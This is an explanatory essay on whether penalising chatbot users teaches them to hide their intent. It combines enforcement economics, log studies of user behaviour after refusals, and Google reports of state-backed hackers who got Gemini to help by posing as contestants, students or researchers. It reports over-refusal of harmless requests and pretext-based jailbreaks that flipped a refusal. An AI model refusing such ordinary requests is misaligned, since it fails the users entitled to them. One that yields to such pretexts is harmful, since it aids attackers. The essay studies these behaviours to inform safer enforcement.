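# Does Punishing Users Teach Them to Hide Their Intent from AI?

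## How a penalty could lead people to hide what they want

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid certain uses, including planning violence, developing weapons and running scams. They enforce these rules with sanctions, meaning any penalty a service imposes on a user for a request or a pattern of use, from a declined question to a permanent ban. Sanctions can stop people from doing harm, but they can also teach people to give a false reason next time, reword the request, or come back under another name. How often that happens, and whether it makes dangerous use harder to find, depends on how people respond to enforcement, which economists and criminologists studied for decades before chatbots existed.

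Candour means stating one's real purpose and circumstances when asking for something. Concealment means disguising one's purpose, wording or identity so that a service does not recognise a request or an account for what it is. A common form is the pretext, a false but plausible reason for asking. Candour matters to enforcement because a chatbot company learns its users' intentions mainly from what they type.

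### The ladder of sanctions

The mildest and most common penalty is refusal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, and to answer neutral questions about violence without operational detail. A refused user loses only the answer, and can reword the question within seconds from the same account.

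The next step is a warning. OpenAI's help page *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes it as a notice, not a suspension, and adds that further violations may bring restrictions or permanent deactivation. Anthropic also warns users whose prompts it believes break its rules, according to *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. For customers who use Claude through its API, it ties the warning to the level of violations across the whole account.

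The penalties more severe than a warning are limits on access, suspension and a ban. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company considers the severity of a violation and any repeats when choosing a response, but it may skip lesser penalties. It has a zero-tolerance policy on help with violence. When it finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately, and it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones.

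Trying to get round the rules is also an offence. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in force since November 2026 forbids "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". The second prohibition applies to some red-teamers, who try to make a system fail so they can report its weaknesses.

Escalation means passing a user's case to someone else, such as a human reviewer, a parent or the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive a notice when OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI intends the notice as support, but a teenager who dreads it may still see it as a penalty. OpenAI also makes referrals, which means it sends information about a user to the police, when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It keeps its criteria for referral flexible because a user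 may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack.

### How a service finds misuse

No company can have staff read every conversation, so enforcement starts with detectors, which are automated systems that flag requests or accounts as likely misuse. OpenAI uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with a list of known forbidden ones). Trained staff then review the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour because, as OpenAI concedes, an automated system may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance.

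A detector's false negative rate is the share of real misuse it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless use it wrongly flags. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 involve real misuse, and its detector has a false negative rate of 20 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The detector catches 80 of the 100 but also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations involves misuse. Human reviewers then have to separate the real misuse from the false alarms. If the company makes the detector less sensitive, it will usually miss more real misuse.

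It is hard to say how many wrong flags end in a wrongful ban. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. The overturned bans were about 3 per cent of appeals, but most banned users never appealed, and people who did nothing wrong may give up on an account as readily as people who did. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to dangerous requests, such as signing up from an unsupported location.

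### Four links, and three other outcomes

The claim that punishment teaches concealment is a chain, and it fails if any link in it fails.

1. The user notices the sanction.
2. The user learns what triggered it.
3. The user conceals instead of stopping.
4. The user is then harder to detect.

Users can react to a penalty only if they notice it, so a company that reviews an account without telling its owner gives that person nothing to react to. How much users learn about what triggered a penalty depends on its type. A refusal is the mildest but reveals the most, because it directly follows a particular prompt and the user can change one phrase and see what happens. Notices about accounts are vaguer. OpenAI's explanation of warnings lists broad reasons such as unsafe content and attempts to bypass safety systems, and its help page on deactivated accounts gives categories such as violence and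 self-harm, or deceptive behaviour and scams.

A user who changes a request to avoid a penalty may have given up the original aim or may be hiding it. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, a law-review article, argues that legal sanctions can give people both a reason to reshape their conduct to escape them and guidance on how to do so. Sometimes this is simply deterrence at work, but it becomes evasion when the new conduct violates the purpose of the rule as much as the old conduct did. A user who drops a request for a bomb recipe and asks about the history of explosives has changed course, while one who asks for the same recipe on behalf of an invented chemistry class is still seeking it. Disguises can also fail, since a clumsy pretext can draw attention and a service can sometimes connect a new account to a banned one.

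Concealment is only one possible response to a penalty. A user may also give up the activity because of the expected penalty (deterrence), move it to another account, service or model (displacement), or keep asking in the same words. Moving to a new account under a false identity is also a form of concealment, and the company may see only that the old account is no longer used. The person who carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, had a second ChatGPT account besides the one OpenAI banned.

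Criminologists make a similar distinction. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) uses "absolute deterrence" for people who refrain altogether and "restrictive deterrence" for those who curtail or modify their offending to reduce the risk of punishment. Some people in the second group only offend less often. Others, such as the crack dealers whom the criminologist Bruce Jacobs studied, develop tactics to avoid arrest, and chatbot users who hide their intent are comparable to them.

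The responses can occur together, as experiments with decoy computers suggest. Researchers set up the machines for hackers to break into and showed some intruders a warning banner. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), the banner shortened intrusions but did not end them immediately or make them less frequent. Wording seems to matter too. In a later experiment that Howell and colleagues describe, a moral appeal had a deterrent effect, while a legal threat and a vaguer threat each led intruders to type more commands.

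### When concealment pays

Economic work on this problem starts with Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which offenders weigh their gain against the expected punishment. Detection costs the state money and a higher fine costs it little, so Becker's reasoning favoured large fines and a low probability of detection. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added offenders who can spend effort to lower their chance of capture, and found that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, stated the general principle that a sanction discourages violations but also encourages people who still commit them to put more into covering them up.

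A small version of this model fits a chatbot user with a forbidden request. The user gains b if the misuse goes undetected. The service detects it with probability p0 if the user is candid, and with a lower probability p1 if the user conceals. A user whom the service catches gets nothing from the request and pays a penalty S. Concealing costs c, in time, effort or a less useful answer. The expected payoffs are:

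- candour: (1 − p0)b − p0S
- concealment: (1 − p1)b − p1S − c
- giving up: 0

Subtracting the payoff of candour from that of concealment shows that concealing is the better of the two when

(p0 − p1)(b + S) > c

The left side is the fall in the chance of detection multiplied by everything the user stands to lose, which is both the gain and the penalty. Because S is inside the bracket, a higher penalty always makes concealed asking more attractive relative to open asking.

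If b = 10, p0 = 0.5, p1 = 0.2 and c = 4, concealing gives the user a higher payoff than being open once 0.3 × (10 + S) exceeds 4, which happens when S passes about 3.3. A user who conceals has a payoff of 4 − 0.2S and gives up only when S reaches 20. If the same user couldn't conceal, the payoff would be 5 − 0.5S and the user would give up at S = 10.

| Penalty S | User who can conceal | User who cannot |
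|---|---|---|
| Below 3.3 | Asks candidly | Asks candidly |
| 3.3 to 10 | Conceals | Asks candidly |
| 10 to 20 | Conceals | Gives up |
| Above 20 | Gives up | Gives up |

A penalty between 3.3 and 10 stops nobody and leaves the service much less able to see what users want. A penalty between 10 and 20 would have stopped the user if hiding had been impossible. A defender of hard enforcement could fairly argue from the table that middling penalties do the damage and that the remedy is to go above 20. But a chatbot company may not be able to go that far. The worst it can do by itself is close an account, and a person who can easily open another loses little. Referral to the police is a much heavier penalty, but OpenAI reserves it for imminent and credible risks to others.

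Users may have reason to conceal their intent even without a penalty. When S is zero, as after a bare refusal, a user conceals if (p0 − p1)b > c. In the example, the left side is 3 and c is 4, so the user stays candid. If rewording a prompt takes less effort, so that c is only 2, the user conceals. Low values of c are plausible in a chat window, where a second attempt takes one more sentence.

In this small model, a harsher penalty cannot increase misuse overall, because S lowers the payoff of both ways of asking. Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, analysed a fuller model along the lines of Malik's, in which offenders choose how much effort to put into avoidance and the enforcer chooses how much to put into detection. For any given level of enforcement, avoidance effort rises with the sanction. Crime can rise too, but only if the enforcer responds to the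 harsher sanction by putting less effort into detection. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, found a related paradox, in which more repressive policy brings fewer arrests while offenders may commit more crimes. An AI company would face this problem if it came to rely on severe bans and let its detection weaken.

Concealment may also act as a punishment in itself. In *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, Tabbach pointed out that hiding burdens offenders, so it may substitute for penalties that burden society more, such as imprisonment. He also questioned whether avoidance is generally a reason to stop short of maximal sanctions. In the worked example, the concealing user loses 4 whether or not the service notices. A person with a forbidden request might lose half an hour inventing a cover story.

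Concealment can be punished too, as OpenAI does when it bans people for circumventing its safeguards, but Sanchirico thought such penalties relatively ineffective. They discourage concealment, but they give people who still conceal a reason to hide that as well, and penalizing the further concealment creates the same problem again, with no natural end. Sanchirico preferred to make effort spent on concealment less effective. If better detection raises p1 from 0.2 to 0.35 in the example, concealment is not the best choice at any penalty. Users ask candidly until S reaches 10 and give up after that. Merely making disguise more laborious is a weaker remedy, since some people will respond by trying harder.

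### What happens to the detector

People differ in how easily they can disguise a request. At S = 5, anyone in the example for whom the effort of disguise is below 4.5 will do it. If 60 per cent of misusers fall below that threshold and the others stay candid, the service catches 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 of them. The share caught falls from 50 to 32 per cent and the false negative rate rises from 50 to 68 per cent, even though the detector is unchanged.

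The penalty may still have been worth imposing. Out of 100 misusers, the service originally missed 50. If 27 of them give up and 60 per cent of the remaining 73 conceal their intent, it misses 68 per cent of 73, which is just under 50. So a penalty that deters more than about a quarter of misusers leaves less undetected misuse than before, even though most of the others learn to hide. But this calculation counts all misusers equally, so it overstates the penalty's benefit if those who gave up were idly curious and those who hid had a plan.

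Innocent users face the same inequality, with the chance of a wrong flag in place of the chance of detection. A nurse, for example, might want to know which drug combinations are fatal. Suppose a frank question has a 10 per cent chance of triggering a flag and a blander one 2 per cent, the answer is worth 10 to the nurse, and the burden of toning the question down is 1. The nurse does better to disguise the question once 0.08 × (10 + S) exceeds 1, so a penalty S of just over 2.5 is enough. Sanchirico expected innocent people to react this way too, but on a smaller scale, because their main protection is that they have refrained from wrongdoing. That protects them less when a detector reacts to words, because an innocent question like the nurse's can still read like a dangerous one.

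Hiding context hurts the nurse, because a question without it tends to get a worse answer. It also hurts the service. Once harmless users routinely leave things out or claim to be writing a novel, odd omissions and thin cover stories become less useful for detecting dangerous users.

### Concealment that nobody counts

A company can count its refusals, warnings and bans, but not the disguises that worked. In the example above, the number of people caught falls from 50 to 32 while the amount of misuse stays the same, and a manager who watched only the number caught might mistake the drop for success. Sanchirico ran into the same problem with firms that destroy incriminating documents, because much of the destruction happens in secret and its full extent is hard to gauge.

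Measuring hiding requires an observer whom the offenders do not suspect. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, studied street markets in Chile, where the government bans the sale of hake, a badly overfished species, every September. They randomly assigned groups of markets to inspections with fines, an information campaign aimed at shoppers, both or neither. Then they sent trained surveyors to pose as customers and try to buy hake. Vendors could sell openly, sell in hiding or stop, which are the three options in the model. Some kept the fish in a cooler behind the price board. Others laid fresh fish on ice and claimed it had been caught in August and frozen before the ban, which made inspectors much less likely to fine them.

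Inspections cut the availability of fresh hake on open display by 17.8 percentage points. When the researchers included hidden and "frozen" fish, the reduction shrank to 13.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. That second estimate has a standard error of 8.9 points, so it is consistent with a large real reduction or none, and it does not show that the fines failed. But measuring only open sales would have made the fines look more effective than the full data support. The information campaign, which carried no penalties, lowered open sales by 13.3 points and all sales by 13.1, with hardly any sign that vendors hid their fish instead.

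In the Chilean trial, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also varied the timing of inspections and found that predictable visits lost their effect as fish vendors worked out the schedule. Frequent visits were less effective than infrequent ones, apparently because vendors learned the loopholes sooner. Selling fish is very different from using a chatbot, but if the finding carries over, users could quickly learn how to get around a model that immediately refuses every forbidden prompt, since this resembles the most frequent inspection possible.

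Chatbot services have no easy counterpart to mystery shoppers, because an observer would have to know what users want independently of what they type. Concealment is mostly discovered when it fails, as when Google found in its records of the Gemini chatbot that hackers had changed their stories, so counts of known cases leave out the most skilful users. Deterrence is just as hard to detect, because case reports begin with people who persisted, and no company has a record of who read a refusal, changed their mind and left.

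## What people do after a chatbot refuses

Two public collections of chatbot conversations show what users typed after a refusal. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where visitors tried various models in 2023. WildChat comes from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their chats.

### A natural experiment in the logs

Comparing users who were refused with users who got answers would be misleading, because the two groups mostly asked for different things. People who send risky prompts tend to stop early whether or not the chatbot refuses. A company could measure the effect of refusals by randomly answering some prompts it would normally refuse, but it would then be giving out material it means to withhold.

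Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found a way to separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the prompt. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. One request for an invented episode of a cartoon series appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. If the prompts are the same and the replies differ only by chance, a difference in what users do next is probably an effect of the refusal.

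The study covers 15 models and about 354,000 conversations. For each conversation Kireyev recorded whether the first reply was a refusal (T = 1) and whether the user then sent another message (Y = 1). The quantity to estimate is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Y(1) is what the user does after a refusal, and Y(0) is what the same user would have done after an answer. The average covers only the conversations that the model refused. A τ of −0.10 would mean that refusals stopped 10 in every 100 refused users from sending another message.

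Nobody can observe whether a refused user would have continued if the chatbot had answered, so Kireyev estimated this from answered prompts with similar meanings and similar scores from an automated moderation tool. The main method predicts each refused user's probability of continuing after an answer and compares it with what the user did. It then corrects the predictions using the answered conversations that most resemble the refused ones. Three other methods used as checks, including one that directly pairs near-duplicate prompts, mostly gave similar results.

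Kireyev analysed 19 pairings of a model with a pool of conversations, and 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message, by between 2.9 percentage points (for GPT-4o) and 17.4 points (for the original GPT-4). In the other six, Kireyev could not distinguish the effect from zero. The adjustment greatly changed some estimates. For a small model called Koala-13b, it shrank the gap between refused and answered users from 21 points to about 3.

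Refusals by the same model could also affect groups of users differently. A GPT-4o refusal led to a drop of 7.6 points among WildChat's general traffic but only 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts. This may be because people with riskier requests are harder to discourage, but the two samples also differ in other ways.

The method could give a wrong result if the measures of meaning and risk miss some feature of a prompt that makes both a refusal and an early exit more likely. In six of the 13 cells, such a feature would have to at least triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. In the other seven, a smaller effect would be enough.

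### The users who carry on

The one exception was users of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the risky sample, among whom a refusal seemed to raise the share who continued by 8.2 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −5.9 to +22.2, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. Kireyev traced the positive figure to persistent individuals who sent the same request again and again. The estimate fell to 1.9 points when the comparison paired only different users. In this group, 41 per cent of the messages that followed a refusal were blank, which made the model produce another reply.

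The outcome measure, Y, equals 1 whenever a user sends another message, so it doesn't distinguish users who are satisfied, annoyed or trying to get past the refusal. Kireyev therefore had a language model sort the follow-up messages from all 13 cells into categories, and compared them with a sample of messages that followed an answer. One category was jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Kireyev grouped these with other forms of escalation, such as threats and manipulation.

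| Next message, if not blank | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Jailbreak or other escalation | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| New topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complaint | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% |

In the table, which covers only people who kept typing, jailbreak-style messages were three times as common after a refusal. This is weaker evidence that refusals teach evasion than it looks, because users sent another message in only about 14 per cent of the roughly 22,000 refused conversations in the 13 cells. Of all the refused conversations, about 7 per cent continued with a repeated or reworded request and a little over 2 per cent with a jailbreak or other escalation.

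Refusals also make some users leave, so comparing only those who stay can exaggerate the increase in jailbreak attempts. Suppose 28 of every 100 users would continue after an answer and 14 after a refusal, a drop of about the size Kireyev estimated for one version of GPT-4 Turbo. At the rates in the table, 1.8 of the 100 would try a jailbreak after an answer and 2.7 after a refusal. That is an increase of half, far less than the threefold difference among those who stayed. Refusals may not cause even this smaller increase, because the two columns of the table come from different prompts. Users whose first message draws a refusal may already have been more willing to try a jailbreak.

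The largest category is also the hardest to interpret because it combines users who resend the same words, users who honestly explain a misunderstanding and users who invent an excuse. Only the last group is hiding anything, and a reviewer who reads the whole conversation, as OpenAI's do, can see both the original request and the excuse.

### Starting again in a new conversation

A user who leaves a conversation after a refusal may still be pursuing the request. *RAW* counts a person as having stopped even if they open a new chat after a refusal and paste in the same prompt. Kireyev gives the example of a user who submitted the same jailbreak twice, leaving when the model refused and continuing when it answered.

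Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, traced requests across conversations. From 275,635 WildChat prompts asking for stories, they grouped those that shared much of their wording, so that each group showed someone revising one idea. When a prompt had an identifiable earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94 per cent of the time. Someone who studied only single conversations would miss nearly all of these revisions.

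Among sensitive prompts, 17 per cent of those that followed a refusal were resends of the same text within two hours, compared with 8 per cent of those that followed an answer. Resending the same text does not disguise anything. The user is hoping to get a different reply by chance, and the average user did about 36 per cent of the time. Users who tried both the old conversation and a new one succeeded roughly four times as often in the new one. They therefore had a reason to start a new conversation that was unrelated to hiding, but doing so still separated the second attempt from the refusal.

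Deshmukh and colleagues also found that in 83 per cent of the groups that contained a jailbreak, it appeared in the first prompt. They concluded that jailbreaking is typically a strategy people bring with them, not a reaction to being refused. This counts against the idea that each refusal pushes an honest user into evasion. But if a user rewrote a refused request from scratch, the new prompt would share too few words with the old one to be put in the same group, so some reactions to refusals would look like first prompts. Users may also have learned from refusals months earlier, or from other people's.

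Long runs of revision are not good evidence of evasion either. People revised sexually explicit stories more than other stories, and models refused explicit prompts far more often (23 per cent, against 1.9 per cent). But the difference in revision remained when Deshmukh and colleagues looked only at groups with no refusals, so most of these people apparently kept revising just because they liked the subject.

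Surveys can record some behaviour that single conversations miss. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. Of the 338 who had met a refusal and answered the follow-up question, 231 (68 per cent) said they had tried to get the refused output anyway. That is much higher than the 14 per cent who carried on in the logs, but the survey asked whether people had ever done it, so someone who accepted nine refusals and contested the tenth would answer yes.

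Of the 231 people, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Many gave more than one reason. One person said the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert did not ask what methods people used, so the 68 per cent includes people who explained themselves honestly as well as people who used tricks.

No public log study seems to have counted false reasons separately. Kireyev's categories do not distinguish them from other rewording, and Deshmukh and colleagues sorted edits by what changed in the story, such as its plot or characters. A log alone could not show whether a reason is false. If a user adds after a refusal that the question is for a nursing course, the text looks the same whether or not the claim is true.

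The logs also predate changes in how models refuse. LMSYS stops in August 2023, and the WildChat conversations in *RAW* end in July 2025. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the refusals. GPT-4o, which supplied two of Kireyev's cells, gave no reason in 92 per cent of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, gave an ethical reason in 92 per cent. A user told that a request is harmful learns more about what triggered the refusal than one told only "I can't help with that", and might use the information to reconsider or to rephrase. Li and colleagues raise both possibilities but did not test them on users.

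### Softer refusals

If a flat refusal provokes people, a gentler one might make them less inclined to resist it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea with 480 people in the United States, who rated 3,840 replies. Each participant received harmless-looking questions, along with a motive to imagine for asking them. The motive for requesting classic jokes, for instance, might be to compile a light-hearted book or to turn the jokes against a group of people. The reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a suggestion of a safer topic, a full answer or "partial compliance", which gives general information without usable detail, much like the safe completions that some AI developers favour.

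Participants liked full answers best, whatever their imagined motive. Partial compliance came second. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The imagined motive made little difference overall, although people playing a malicious role resented a refusal more than people playing an innocent one.

Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues rated prewritten replies and could not ask again. People who feel better about a partial answer may be less likely to invent a story, but the study did not test this. Participants acting out a harmful motive also lost nothing if they did not get the information.

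Another reason partial compliance might reduce concealment is that users may not notice it. In the experiment, it contained no statement of refusal, and users who don't realize they have been penalized may not learn to disguise their intent. However, honest users may mistake a deliberately vague answer for the best one available.

Explaining a refusal also helped in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, though less than partial compliance. The benefit may fade when refusals are repeated. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, of which none, two or four were refused. With two refusals, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant.

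The system in this experiment explained its refusals by saying that it lacked enough information or that its information conflicted. Neither reason concerns safety or gives users a rule to work around. An explanation that names a forbidden purpose might please people just as much, but also show them what to leave out next time. Kireyev found weak evidence that the length of a refusal matters in real use. With one GPT-4 Turbo version, short refusals reduced the rate at which users continued the conversation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and users who stayed after a long refusal may have stayed to argue.

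### Feeling misread, and wanting to explain

Refusals can do more damage when the conversation is personal. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental-health conversations and interviewed six users and ten mental-health professionals. One user had found it easier to be honest with a chatbot than with a person because it did not seem to judge. When this user mentioned that alcohol had become more tiring with age, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. The user felt unsupported and suspicious, "not sure what they're gonna use the information for". Losing trust over a harmless remark like this could make someone say less next time.

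Other users described shame, anger and a sense of losing a friend. After ChatGPT refused, one switched to Gemini rather than disguising their intent. Another was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to recommend outside help. In line with these mixed reactions, survey participants rated the short-term effect of refusals at 3.49 on average and the long-term effect at 4.07, close to the neutral midpoint of 4 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Most of the professionals supported sending people in crisis to human care even if the handover felt cold.

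Not everyone wanted softer refusals. One user preferred blunt ones because they showed that something in the message had triggered the system. This user found gentle redirection harder to recognise and said it made the whole conversation feel less trustworthy. Clear signals helped this user understand the limits, but they would be equally useful to someone trying to get around those limits.

Six users are too few to show how common any of these reactions are, and Tang and colleagues collected their refusal scenarios mainly from online complaints. The clearest account of people becoming less open came from a clinician describing human therapy. When the clinician had to report a client's suicidal intent, the client often felt betrayed and reacted along the lines of "Now, I'm not going to tell you anything." The clinician could hope to repair the relationship over later sessions, but doubted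 that a chatbot could.

Several users wanted a chance to clarify what they meant before the chatbot refused. They suggested that it say how it had understood them and ask whether that was right. A person whose remark about alcohol had come across as a medical question could have corrected the mistake in one reply.

Models respond to reasons they cannot check. Zheng and colleagues also gave their questions to nine models, first with no motive and then with a benign or a malicious one. When a question looked harmless, the models often answered if the motive was benign and held back if it was malicious. This is sensible when users are candid, but a user can also get an answer by typing a one-sentence false reason. State-backed hackers have tried to exploit this weakness in Gemini. A clarifying question would help a user whose intent was misread, but someone with a harmful aim could infer from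 it that a better reason might be enough.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT's replies indicated which purposes would allow it to discuss methods, and that their son then used one as a pretext. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death, saying that the teenager had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two sides therefore disagree about whether he learned the pretext from the refusals or came up with it himself. Kireyev's method cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it records that a user came back after a refusal but not where the new story came from.

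## Hackers who changed their story after Gemini refused them

In at least one case, a company's records show where the new story came from. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) covers how state-backed and criminal hackers use Gemini, Google's chatbot. One group in the report, which Google links to China, used Gemini to write bait for phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files) and to develop tools for taking data out of other people's networks.

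In one conversation the group asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The hackers then presented the request as part of a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people practise breaking into systems, and Gemini gave them information they could misuse to exploit the system. They then used the same story in many other requests, including ones about phishing and about attacking particular software and email services. Google judged that the group "appeared to learn from this interaction".

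Gemini also refused requests from TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group that was using it to research custom malware. The group posed sometimes as a student finishing a university project and sometimes as someone writing a paper or article on cybersecurity. Google likened this to the competition story but described the sequence less exactly, without saying which request Gemini refused first or which pretexts got an answer.

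### What the refusal taught

The China-linked case closely fits the first three links of the chain. The hackers saw the refusal, worked out that a different purpose might change the answer, and disguised theirs instead of stopping, without needing any further penalty to do so.

But the hackers learned to use the story partly because Gemini accepted it. If Gemini had refused the second version too, they would have learned that competition stories fail, and might have tried another story or given up. So the case counts less against refusing than against refusing a request and then granting it for a one-line excuse. If Gemini had answered the first request, the hackers wouldn't have needed a pretext, but they would have got help sooner.

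These hackers also deceive people for a living, so the refusal is very unlikely to have taught them to lie, though they did learn from it where a lie would be useful. An ordinary user might react quite differently to a refusal.

Google's later reports contain more pretexts, but none with such a clear sequence. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes APT31, a group based in China that posed as a security researcher while asking how to attack specific targets in the United States. The May 2026 edition describes UNC2814, which invented a story about auditing a device and told Gemini to act as a security expert.

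| Group | Refusal before the pretext? | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked group | Yes | Posed as a contestant and kept the story |
| TEMP.Zagros | Probably, but the order is not exact | Posed as a student or an author |
| APT31 | Gemini's safeguards responded, but the order is unclear | Posed as a security researcher |
| UNC2814 | None reported | Posed as a device researcher |
| UNC795 | Gemini refused, but Google reported no pretext | Kept coming back |

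APT31 and UNC2814 may have prepared their stories before they first prompted Gemini. That would match Deshmukh and colleagues' finding that most jailbreaks by ordinary users were already in the first version of a prompt.

UNC795, another group based in China, is the best opposing case. According to the February report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, it used Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and develop tools for its break-ins. Its activity set off Gemini's safety systems, and Gemini refused when the group tried to create things that Google's policies forbid. The group kept using Gemini, presumably because it was still useful for the rest of their work. Google eventually disabled the group's accounts.

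Some malicious requests look harmless without a cover story. In September 2025 Google found malware it calls HONESTCUE, which sent Gemini short programming requests and used the returned code as one stage of an attack. Google thought it unlikely that anyone would consider the requests malicious without knowing about the malware. This is concealment by omission, and asking users for their reasons would catch it only if it were done for ordinary programming requests too.

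### Whether the pretext hid them

The fourth link, that users who hide their intent are harder to detect, held for Gemini but not for Google as a whole. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified the China-linked group and TEMP.Zagros, disabled the accounts and other assets they were using, and passed its findings to Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. Google then strengthened the model and its classifiers to refuse similar requests.

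One likely reason is that the investigators had evidence besides the chats. Google's reports also draw on its research into hacking groups and on work by Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins. A false story told to a chatbot does not remove the traces a group leaves on a victim's network. Most people who misuse a chatbot leave no such traces. If someone is planning an attack alone, the company may know them only through one account, and a good pretext could then hide much more.

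Google did not say how long the competition story worked before anyone noticed. The hackers may have used it for only a day, in which case the refusal caused little trouble, or for months, getting help that Gemini would otherwise have withheld.

A defender of hard enforcement can still find a good deal of support in this episode, because Google's response didn't depend on the hackers being honest. Gemini's refusal forced them to invent a new story, which gave Google an example to train against, and Google then took away their accounts.

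### The honest contestant

Google pointed out that the same questions would be benign coming from a real contestant. Capture-the-flag competitions are a common way to learn security work, and contestants have good reason to ask how to break into the systems the organisers give them.

Suppose 1,000 people a week tell a chatbot that they are in a competition, and five of them are hackers. If both groups ask the same things, a classifier that reads only the request cannot tell them apart, and refusing everyone turns away 199 honest people for every hacker. Refusals also hurt the hackers less, because they can switch to another story, as TEMP.Zagros did, while honest contestants have only the true one.

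Once a service treats the word "competition" as suspicious, a student has the same reason as the nurse in the earlier example to leave out a harmless fact or claim another purpose that still works. Here, though, other people have made the honest explanation suspicious by lying.

Besides the stated reason, a service could consider whether the target is a practice system or a real company's mail server, and whether the account shows a term of coursework or was opened yesterday. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that Google was still analysing how benign use differs from misuse, to balance usefulness against security, but it gave no figure for how many honest users the stronger classifiers refuse. Verified access for security professionals would help some of these users, though beginners may have no credentials.

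### What the hackers gave away

TEMP.Zagros, the group that posed as a student, also exposed part of its operation by mistake when it asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained an encryption key and the address of a server that the group used to control its malware. Google used this information to disrupt the group's wider campaign, which it could not have done by closing accounts alone.

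So the group was hiding its purpose while exposing its equipment. A purpose is easier to hide, because giving a false one takes only a sentence, while a programmer who wants help with real code has to show the code or first remove whatever is revealing. That is not very hard either, and other groups may be more careful now that Google has published the story.

Users who give no cover story can reveal more. APT42, another Iranian group, tried to build a tool for searching personal data and described the data to Gemini. Google could see from the descriptions that the group wanted to link phone numbers to their owners and track people's travel. According to the February 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, a group called UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts,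 in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Its requests to Gemini had shown whom it would target next, and a company that notices such requests in time can warn those people.

This is a valid reason not to close every suspicious account immediately. If a company quietly keeps an account open, the user has no ban to learn from. The company could keep refusing the dangerous requests, as Gemini did with UNC795, and study the rest.

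But while the company watches, the hackers keep getting help. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that malicious users most often use chatbots for research and troubleshooting, much as everyone else does. A model that refuses only obviously dangerous requests still speeds up the rest of a hacking group's work. Google did not say whether it had left any account open on purpose, and the exposed server looks more like luck than the result of a policy. If a group is already attacking people, banning it early may well prevent more harm than watching it for another month.

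### After the ban

The May 2026 report describes hackers who can easily replace a banned account. Some use software that registers paid accounts automatically, and some pool many accounts and send their requests through relays, intermediate servers that hide who sent them. Google wrote that automated registration protects malicious activity from bans, because a group with a steady supply of accounts can treat each one as disposable.

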